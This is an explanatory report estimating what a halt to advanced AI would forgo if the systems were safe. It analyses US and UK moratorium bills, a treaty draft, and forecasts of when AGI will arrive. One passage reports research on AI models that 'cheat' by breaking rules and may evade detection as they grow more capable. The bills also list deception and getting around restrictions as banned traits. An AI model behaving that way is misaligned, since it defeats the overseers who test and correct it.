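# What a Halt to Advanced AI Would Cost if the Halted Systems Were Safe

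## What "the cost if the systems were safe" means

A moratorium on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal halt to the development of some class of AI systems, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (a ban). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed both in the United States Congress. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI that surpasses people across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Supporters of such laws fear that these systems could kill or disempower people on an enormous scale. Nobody knows how likely that is, and a law that stops dangerous systems may also stop harmless ones. The cost of a moratorium if the systems were safe is what society would give up by halting them, chiefly economic output and medical progress.

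### Four cases

There are four cases, because a legislature either passes a ban or does not, and the systems either would have been safe or would have caused a catastrophe.

| | The systems would have been safe | The systems would have been catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **No ban** | People receive the benefits | Catastrophe |
| **Ban** | **People forgo the benefits (the cost if safe)** | The ban averts the catastrophe |

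A ban on systems that would have been safe is like a false positive in a medical test. A healthy patient whose scan shows a tumour goes through the pain and expense of an operation he didn't need. Operating may still have been the right decision, depending on how often such scans are wrong and how bad the disease is. But a pathologist can examine the tissue afterwards and find no tumour. After a ban, nobody builds the system, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe, and official statistics don't record the lost income and cures.

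Lifting a rule sometimes shows that it was a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety strategy of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It cites airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe, as an example of how premature rules can reduce benefits with no matching reduction in harm. The parallel is loose, because the American rules that Congress began to lift in 1978 governed fares and routes, while the federal safety rules stayed in force.

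The table also leaves out time. A system that would be catastrophic if a company built it next year might be safe after five more years of research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that the chance of a disastrous launch falls as safety work advances, and asks how long it is worth waiting for that improvement while people keep dying of ordinary causes. A pause that gives researchers time to make such a system safe belongs in the right-hand column, because without the pause the system would have caused a catastrophe and brought few if any benefits. The left-hand column holds only systems that would already have been safe when they would have appeared without a pause.

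### A comparison between two futures

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. The cost if the systems were safe is the opportunity cost of the ban, so we measure it by comparing the future under the ban with the future without it, rather than with today's standard of living. Suppose a country's output is 100 today and would reach 120 in ten years with a ban, or 150 without one. The country would be richer under the ban than it is today, but the ban would still cost it 30 in the tenth year. AI tools that the ban allows and cures that researchers would find anyway don't affect the cost, because they exist in both futures.

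American agencies appraise ordinary regulations in much the same way, against a baseline in which the rule does not exist. Their guidance is Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget rescinded a 2023 revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text.

A pause, or a ban that a later legislature repeals, postpones benefits, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how many years one counts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. Under one policy, the laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows its original development path some months late, with all spare computing power still going to safety.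 Its customers lose the whole value of the service over two years, but only 13% of it over five.

### Cost if safe and expected cost

The cost if safe takes safety for granted. To get the expected cost, one multiplies it by the probability that the systems would have been safe. If a ban would forfeit benefits worth 100 units, and the chance of safety is 70%, then

expected cost = 0.7 × 100 = 70 units.

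Someone who puts the chance of safety at 20% gets an expected cost of 20. The two can agree on the 100 while disagreeing about the probability, which is a good reason to estimate the 100 separately. Neither 70 nor 20 is enough to judge the ban by, since neither accounts for the harm that the ban might prevent.

Multiplying the average value of the halted systems by their average chance of being safe can overstate the expected cost, because a more powerful system is likely to be both more valuable and more dangerous. Suppose a ban is equally likely to stop either of two systems. The modest one is worth 40 if safe and has a 90% chance of being safe; the powerful one is worth 160 if safe and has a 50% chance. The average value is 100 and the average chance of safety is 70%, so multiplying the averages again gives 70. But the expected cost is 36 for the modest system and 80 for the powerful one,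 which average to 58. An estimate that combines the benefits of the most capable AI imaginable with the odds of safety for a less capable system will also overstate the loss.

Gan avoids the problem by reporting lost service and the risk of catastrophe separately, without converting one into the other. Under one policy, customers lose 13% of five years' service and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. He takes the 75%, which is an assumption, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

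### Degrees of safety

A system can do a good deal of damage without causing a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" only for incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. That includes the permanent destruction of humanity but not a fatal self-driving car crash. They leave the exact threshold between the two for society to decide.

Many harms fall below the line. In testimony to the House of Representatives in December 2025, Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer advocacy group, listed automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud among the harms that AI already causes. Opponents of a slowdown also concede some harms. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion piece, the Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) accepts that people will lose their jobs to automation.

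The cost if safe is therefore a net figure. If the stopped systems would have brought gains of 100 and ordinary harms of 15, the ban forfeits 85. Only the additional harms count, because fraud that criminals commit with existing tools goes on with or without a ban. Gross domestic product (GDP) alone can't give this net figure. A bank that hires more staff to catch AI-assisted fraudsters adds to measured output without making anyone better off. Lost jobs are hard to count for a different reason, which is that only some of a worker's losses are net losses. When software takes over a translator's work, her customers save much of what she loses in fees, but the months she spends unemployed and the skill that nobody will pay for again are losses with no matching gain.

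The exact line between ordinary harm and catastrophe matters less than using the same line throughout. A disaster that kills ten thousand people can be counted as lowering the probability of safety or as reducing the net benefit, but it must not be counted as both.

### Direct costs and the rest

Lost output and lost health are direct costs of a moratorium because they follow from the absence of the systems themselves. Two other kinds of cost, enforcement and geopolitical, often appear beside them. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, provides for a new federal regulator, which would need a budget and inspectors, and companies would spend money on compliance. Geopolitical costs fall on one country because another did not stop. Liccardo's main argument, that China will write the rules if the United States slows down, concerns this kind of cost.

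The cost if the systems were safe includes only direct costs. It excludes geopolitical costs, which depend on which other countries join the halt. A treaty that bound every country could remove the geopolitical costs while leaving the direct costs as large as before, or larger.

### AGI, superintelligence and two units for health

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Google (2025) describes it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent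 AI* (2026). On a loose definition, AGI may already have arrived, in which case a ban can no longer delay it. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also hard to interpret without knowing which definition they use.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Legislators have used the word more broadly. The summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which would include AGI as Google defines it. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams, the wording covered only AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Bostrom defines both terms loosely because, he says, his argument does not depend on exactly where the boundary lies. A statute needs a specific boundary, and so does any account of what the statute would forfeit.

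Economists commonly measure health in two units. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life weighted by the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Two years at half health make one QALY. An arthritis drug that raises a patient's health from 0.8 to 0.9 for ten years without lengthening his life also adds one QALY, a benefit that a count of deaths would miss.

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money a society will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and real incomes rose. The 2025 figure is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $142 to cut their own risk of death by one in 100,000, which would prevent one expected death among them. It describes how people trade money against small risks and does not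 put a price on any particular person. Because people who die stop working, adding lost GDP to the dollar value of lost lives counts part of the loss twice.

### Claims without a number

People who object to a ban on these grounds seldom estimate how much would be lost. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank for science and technology policy, argued in a statement on the Sanders–Casar bill that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said a sweeping ban would sacrifice "much of that promise", but did not quantify the loss further. Castro had earlier made a stronger claim in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, that prohibition would halt scientific progress. That cannot be literally true, because scientists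 made progress for centuries without advanced AI and would keep the AI tools they already have.

Castro also warns that China will not stop just because the United States does, which weakens his other complaint that a ban in one country forfeits the benefits outright. If Chinese laboratories carry on and their systems turn out safe, some of the resulting drugs and materials will reach American patients and firms anyway, though perhaps later and at a price.

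Shah and colleagues had far more room, in a paper of over a hundred pages with a section on the benefits of AGI. They observe that never building AGI would avoid all its harms but give up "massive benefits", and that a decision to do so needs "significant evidence and careful consideration". They cite two very large sums. The first, $732 trillion of additional GDP by 2100, is the value of bringing every child in the world up to basic skills by any means, and they don't specify how much of it AGI would contribute. The second comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines AGI raising living standards everywhere to a level that would be respectable in a rich country. This would multiply world GDP by ten, about the same factor by which it grew between 1820 and 2010, and Russell values it at $13,500 trillion.

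Russell's figure is the value of having AGI compared with never having it. It discounts future gains by 5% a year, which makes a permanent gain worth twenty times its annual amount. The $13,500 trillion therefore corresponds to about $675 trillion a year, beginning at once. If the tenfold rise took decades to arrive, a year's delay would cost far less in present value. Gan does estimate the cost of slowing down, but his 13% covers only the services that one laboratory sells and comes from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments.

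A usable estimate of the cost if safe needs four quantities, and Russell's sum addresses only the last of them.

- **Which systems the law stops.** A ban that spares the software used to design drugs forfeits less medicine than one that catches it.
- **How long it stops them.** If the net benefit were a steady 50 units a year, a delay of two years would cost 100.
- **When AGI would have come without the ban.** A law that expires before anyone could have built AGI may delay it very little, provided that research carries on in the meantime.
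- **What AGI would have delivered.** Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, but that number includes every death from every cause, and a safe AGI would have prevented some unknown share of them, probably a small one at first.

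## Which AI systems the proposed laws would stop

The Sanders–Casar bill permanently bans superintelligence, bans any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, and pauses work on the largest models until a new regulator is ready. A system that escapes one restriction can still fall under another.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under the sponsors' announcement, which appears in full in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds people across most domains or if it could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that was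 mediocre at most things but able to overthrow a government would therefore qualify.

The one-page summary of 3 September was broader. Sanders and Casar included AI that matches people and any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a model that needed only a little extra training to become AGI would already have been illegal. A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence". The sponsors' documents were therefore inconsistent about AGI from the start. Their description of the bill as introduced keeps the higher threshold and omits the phrase about easy modification.

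The change of wording makes little difference for AGI, because the bill also covers precursors to superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who examined the bill's text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six listed traits, even for private use inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

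The bill in effect bans AGI without naming it, because an AGI would probably be able to do AI research, much of which consists of writing and testing software. The ban on precursors also appears to be permanent. If it is, people would go without the benefits of AGI for as long as the law stayed in force, even after the pause had ended.

### The pause

The pause applies to models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a limit that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, developers may not train or modify a covered model, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job), or deploy it if they had not already released it. The Standard reports that the pause ends once the department is fully staffed and has established the safety rules that the bill requires. After that, according to Roll Call, companies would submit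 plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

That condition has no deadline. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do the same by withholding money. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported. If his administration neglected the department, it would prolong a halt he opposes. To shorten the halt, he would have to set up the department quickly, perhaps with weak rules.

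Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, but both bills were still in committee when Landes described the party's plans in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs under new numbers. Trump could veto the new version, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, and the bill would set up something close to such licensing after the pause.

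The next version may also be narrower. Casar said in a podcast interview released on 11 November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Schlangen notes that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it, so a skinny bill would probably have to rely on something like the first precursor trait.

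### What 10^25 operations means

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while a computer works through text or other data in small pieces called tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the work at about six operations for each parameter and each token:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, so the pause applies. A compute threshold is practical because a company can calculate this total before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips the company used and how long they ran.

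### Four systems under the Sanders–Casar bill

Chemists use **protein-structure models** to predict the shapes of proteins and find drugs that will bind to them. Training one with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/300 of the limit, so the pause would not affect it. The bill could cover it only under the weapons trait, if the department concluded that it also helped people design toxins. That is less likely for a model that only predicts the shapes of known proteins than for one that designs new proteins.

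Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a frontier model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and was already on sale. If the model had none of the precursor traits, the hospital could keep using it, because the bar on deployment applies only to unreleased systems. But nobody could fine-tune it on the hospital's records until the pause ended, however little extra computing that took. The hospital might get some of the same benefit by supplying the relevant records with each question, which doesn't change the model's parameters, or by fine-tuning a model below the limit. It would lose the difference in benefit between the fine-tuned frontier model and the best of these substitutes.

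**An agent that automates research.** An agent is a program that carries out a task of many steps on its own. If the task is AI research, the bill bans the agent however little computing went into it, because it has the first precursor trait. An agent that runs chemistry experiments is harder to classify, because the trait depends on what a system can do, not what its owner uses it for. If the agent relies on a general model, it may also be able to write and test machine-learning code, in which case the laboratory has a banned system. Specialised software that schedules robots and reads their measurements would be legal.

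The penalties would increase the number of lawful AI systems that people stop building. Some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company may drop a useful laboratory agent if its legal status is doubtful.

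If the next flagship general model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic took 10^25 operations or more to train, the developer could not train it during the pause. The department could approve it afterwards, but the public would have lost the benefits of the intervening years. The department could not approve a model that exceeded people across most domains or showed a precursor trait, so the public would never get it. Under a skinny bill, the developer could train the model but would break the law if it turned out to be good enough at AI research.

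### Whether the bill bans AI that people already use

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would outlaw models that the leading laboratories have already built. He points out that the sponsors claimed in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

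The bill could prohibit some chatbots already on the market. Its pause spares them, but its ban on precursors covers possession and deployment as well as development. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but neither statement rules out a ban on some of them.

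The sponsors seem to have intended a narrower ban. In the September announcement, Casar described the forbidden capability as AI developing new AI "instead of humans". A coding assistant that helps a human researcher work faster does not replace her, so it would be legal on that reading. But the bill covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research as well as those that automate it, and a very good coding assistant might greatly accelerate it. The trait of deceiving humans could cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. The wording Schlangen quotes supports his argument about the most capable models, but his case is weaker for older ones with modest coding skills.

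Existing chatbots might remain available in a reduced form. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to modify a system or disconnect it from the internet. But finding software flaws so that engineers can repair them takes much the same skill as hacking, and a chatbot without that skill is a worse product. If the broad reading prevailed, people would also lose benefits they enjoy today, and the losses would begin at once instead of when AGI would have arrived.

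### A bill about buildings, a treaty and a British bill

Sanders's earlier bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop all construction and upgrades of AI data centers from the day of enactment, including work already underway, but it would not ban any models. A site counts as an AI data center if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if its capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would meet this second definition even if it never ran an AI model.

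The bill has no exemption for medicine or narrow AI. Existing data centers could keep operating, so a laboratory could still train its next model by using machines that would otherwise serve its customers. The main effect would be a shortage of computing power. Supply would be almost fixed, so prices would rise as demand grew, and a university group that designs antibiotics would have to bid against companies that sell chatbots. The shortage would spread abroad because the bill forbids exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

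The moratorium has no fixed end date. It ends only after Congress enacts a long list of protections, including federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and guarantees that new data centers will not raise electricity bills. One of the laws enacting them must also explicitly end the moratorium. A later Congress could instead repeal the moratorium with an ordinary bill.

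Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar limit, and further training of a finished model at 10^23. Developers would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training, since better methods would let developers train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap.

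The MIRI draft would allow the treaty's governing body to exempt narrow AI in fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in some cases above the ceiling. How much of the medical loss this would avoid depends on whether specialised models can do the work that general ones would have done. The draft sets no end date for the restrictions, which would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers that prompted them.

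The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, has no numerical ceiling. *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. The ban covers a system that can seriously damage British security because it can subvert or neutralise the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the bill as introduced. An AGI that matched people at every intellectual task but could not get past those authorities would fall outside this definition.

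As in the American bill, the precursors extend the ban much further. ControlAI's draft lists four skills: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has such a skill only if it can use it without meaningful human control over the important steps. Anyone who deliberately tries to make a system materially better at one of these skills commits an offence. So does anyone who intentionally works on automated AI research if the AI would shape the agenda or methods without a person approving each important stage in advance. The draft would allow a coding assistant whose user approves every design, but the Sanders–Casar bill could ban the same assistant for greatly accelerating research.

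Under the draft, a developer who deliberately works towards superintelligence could not defend the work by saying that he meant to "produce benefits of any kind", or that it was a by-product of other research. But ministers would have to explain to Parliament why the precautions they impose on developers are no stricter than the threats require, and review that explanation at least every six months. One compulsory precaution is to filter out training data that could strengthen a precursor skill, so a medical model could remain legal but lose some useful knowledge of virology.

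ControlAI's stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain" the prevention of superintelligence in Britain and to secure an international prohibition, so it evidently wants a lasting ban. The bill is unlikely to become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely pass without government support.

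The same four systems would fare differently under these three designs.

| | Data center bill (S. 4214) | MIRI treaty draft | UK bill (ControlAI's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein-structure model** | Legal on existing machines | Legal, with advance notice | Legal unless it strengthens a precursor skill |
| **Hospital's fine-tuned model** | Legal on existing machines | Legal if fine-tuning takes no more than 10^23 operations | Legal unless it strengthens a precursor skill |
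| **AI research agent** | Legal on existing machines | Stopped | Stopped unless a person approves each important stage |
| **Next general model** | Legal, but short of computing power | Stopped above 10^24 operations | Probably stopped, since broad improvements tend to strengthen precursor skills |

### Why no trigger can pick out the safe systems

A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model, so it can treat a model that learned about the weather the same as one that learned about software flaws. The 100-billion-parameter model described above would cross the threshold between 15 and 20 trillion training tokens, but crossing it would not make the model dangerous. The threshold can also miss dangerous systems. The sponsors warn that AI can create viruses never seen before, and a specialised biological model might do so after training with far fewer than 10^25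 operations.

Progress in training methods makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in three years, and soon afterwards an unchanged limit would no longer cover it. The annual adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill would let the department lower the limit to keep pace, but each reduction would extend the pause to more harmless models, including specialised scientific ones.

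Testing what a model can do is more informative than counting operations, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe either. Many dangerous abilities have good uses, and a model that can redesign a virus for gene therapy may be able to redesign one as a weapon. Safety also depends on who has access to a model and on how it behaves. One model may reliably refuse to help a terrorist while an equally capable one complies.

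A regulator could test a system's behaviour directly, but a good result might be misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied models that "cheat" by pursuing tasks outside their instructions or against explicit rules. According to Mondaq, the institute's research suggests that such cheating could become harder to detect as models grow more capable. If so, the most capable systems, which might bring the largest benefits, would also be the hardest to verify as safe.

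Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. If he is right, there is a case for stopping every system that comes close to superintelligence. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department would review systems case by case to tell safe ones from dangerous ones, but it could begin only when the pause ends. Until then, the bill would halt both safe and dangerous models above the threshold, and the loss depends on what developers would have built during the pause.

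## How the date of AGI changes the length of the delay

How long a ban delays AGI depends on when AGI would have arrived without the ban and on how much research the ban stops. If nobody could have built AGI before 2050 anyway, a ten-year ban that ended in 2037 might not delay it at all if researchers kept working during the ban. If the ban stopped their work, AGI might not arrive until 2060.

### Two models of delay

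In the **fixed-date model**, research carries on during the ban, but nobody may build or use AGI until the ban ends. If E is the year in which the ban ends and T is the year in which AGI would have arrived without it, the delay D is

D = max(0, E − T).

Suppose a ban runs from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037. If AGI would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2030, the ban delays it by seven years. If it would have arrived in 2040, the ban doesn't delay it.

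In the **stopped-progress model**, the ban halts the research itself. If L is the length of the ban and f is the share of progress that it stops, then

D = f × L,

provided that AGI would have arrived after the ban began and that researchers could not finish it before the ban ended. When a ten-year ban stops all progress (f = 1), laboratories in 2037 pick up where they left off in 2027, and everything they would have built comes ten years late. When it stops half, researchers make five years' progress in ten, and AGI that was at least five years away comes five years late. If AGI was only three years away, they finish it after six years, three years late, unless the law also forbids them to build it.

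If AGI is distant, a ban therefore causes little loss in the fixed-date model. The same isn't true in the stopped-progress model, where a ban that moves AGI from 2030 to 2040 would also move it from 2050 to 2060. The later delay may still matter less. At the 5% discount rate that Russell uses, a loss that begins in 2050 counts 38% as much as an equal loss that begins in 2030. Many people alive today will also have died by 2050 with or without a ban, so a delay after that date would not affect them, but it would affect younger people and those not yet born.

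Most proposed laws would both forbid AGI for a time and slow research. The delay is then whichever of the two effects is larger:

D = max(E − T, f × L).

A ten-year ban that stops half of all progress would delay AGI by seven years if AGI were three years away when the ban began. Researchers could have it ready after six years but would have to wait for the ban to end. If AGI were thirteen years away, the delay would be five years, from 2040 to 2045, because researchers would make five years' progress during the ban and need eight more years afterwards.

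### Which laws stop research

MIRI's draft treaty comes closest to the stopped-progress model. Because it restricts research as well as large training runs, f would be close to 1 if countries obeyed it. No proposal fits the fixed-date model that closely. A law that let laboratories do everything short of finishing AGI would fit, but it would do little to reassure people who fear the technology, since someone could steal a nearly finished system and complete it.

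The Sanders–Casar bill falls in between. During its pause, researchers could still test ideas on small models, and chipmakers could keep improving their chips. After the pause, large training runs could resume, but the ban on AI that automates or greatly accelerates AI research would remain.

A ban on that kind of AI alone, like Casar's proposed skinny bill, would stop a smaller share of progress, and recent evidence gives a rough idea of how much. The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Without that help, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its earlier rate instead of twice, so a ban that removed all of it would stop

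f = (2 − 1.2) / 2 = 40%

of progress. Over ten years that makes a delay of four years, or longer if AGI would have come before 2033. METR thinks the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which puts f between 18% and 53%. Even the upper figure could be too low for a long ban, because AI would probably have taken over more of the research each year. On the other hand, a law that still allowed ordinary coding assistants would stop less.

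Sanders's data center bill needs separate treatment because it would slow research without forbidding AGI. AGI could therefore arrive while the bill's moratorium was still in force. If a shortage of computing power slowed progress by 30%, the last three years of work before AGI would take about 4.3 years, a delay of 1.3 years.

### Catching up after a ban

The stopped-progress model assumes that research resumes at its old pace, but research might go faster for a while. Chipmakers would have kept improving chips for other customers, so a laboratory with the same budget could train a much larger model in 2037 than in 2027. Researchers would also have a decade of ideas from theory and small experiments to try.

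Suppose a ban stops all progress from 2027 to 2037, and laboratories then work at twice the normal pace until they have made up the lost decade. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2040, they still have thirteen years of progress to make when the ban ends. They finish in six and a half years, so AGI comes three and a half years late. If AGI would otherwise have come in 2047 or later, they catch up completely and the ban causes no delay. The table gives the delay in years for this ban.

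| AGI without a ban (start of year) | Research continues | Half of progress stops | All progress stops, then doubles in pace | All progress stops, then resumes at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2033 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 2040 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 2050 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If AGI is distant and research catches up quickly after a ban, the ban again causes little delay, even if it stops all research while it lasts. But research could also resume slowly, which could make the delay longer than the ban itself. Experienced staff would have found other careers, and investors might fear another ban. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would also have lost their AI research tools and would have to rebuild them to regain their old speed.

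### What forecasters are forecasting

T should be the date on which AGI would arrive if no government stopped it. Forecasters who predict what will actually happen have to allow for the chance of a ban, which makes their dates somewhat late for this purpose. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem because its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, as it clarified in August 2026.

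Its dates may also be too early because companies can slow down without a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If these companies slow down, T moves later, and a ban adds less delay in the fixed-date model.

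AI Futures Project's best-known dates are for an "automated coder", which might fall short of AGI. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a system might still be poor at choosing experiments, and worse at law or medicine. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, its director Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028, meaning he thought an automated coder was as likely as not to exist by then. His colleague Eli Lifland gave a median of mid-2030.

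The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. In January, Lifland's median estimate for its arrival was about the start of 2035, and the April update moved it roughly a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033. The fixed-date formula gives a delay of 3.5 years with his AGI date and 6.5 years with his automated-coder date.

Even the date for an automated coder depends on rough guesses. In August the AI Futures Project added a method that starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 takes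 almost nine doublings and gives a date in 2030.

In July 2026, user forecasts on the website Metaculus pointed to August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second milestone requires passing harder tests, including having a robot assemble a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, assuming it does, forecast 2050. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR examined Anthropic.

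### The evidence from November

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the forecasters, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AGI, as they define it, arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

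The group's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates implied. When the group kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate for November, the median date for a superhuman researcher fell to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned that its modelling might contain errors.

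METR's findings are harder to assess. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Infobae reports that METR also thinks the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

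Outsiders can't verify most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

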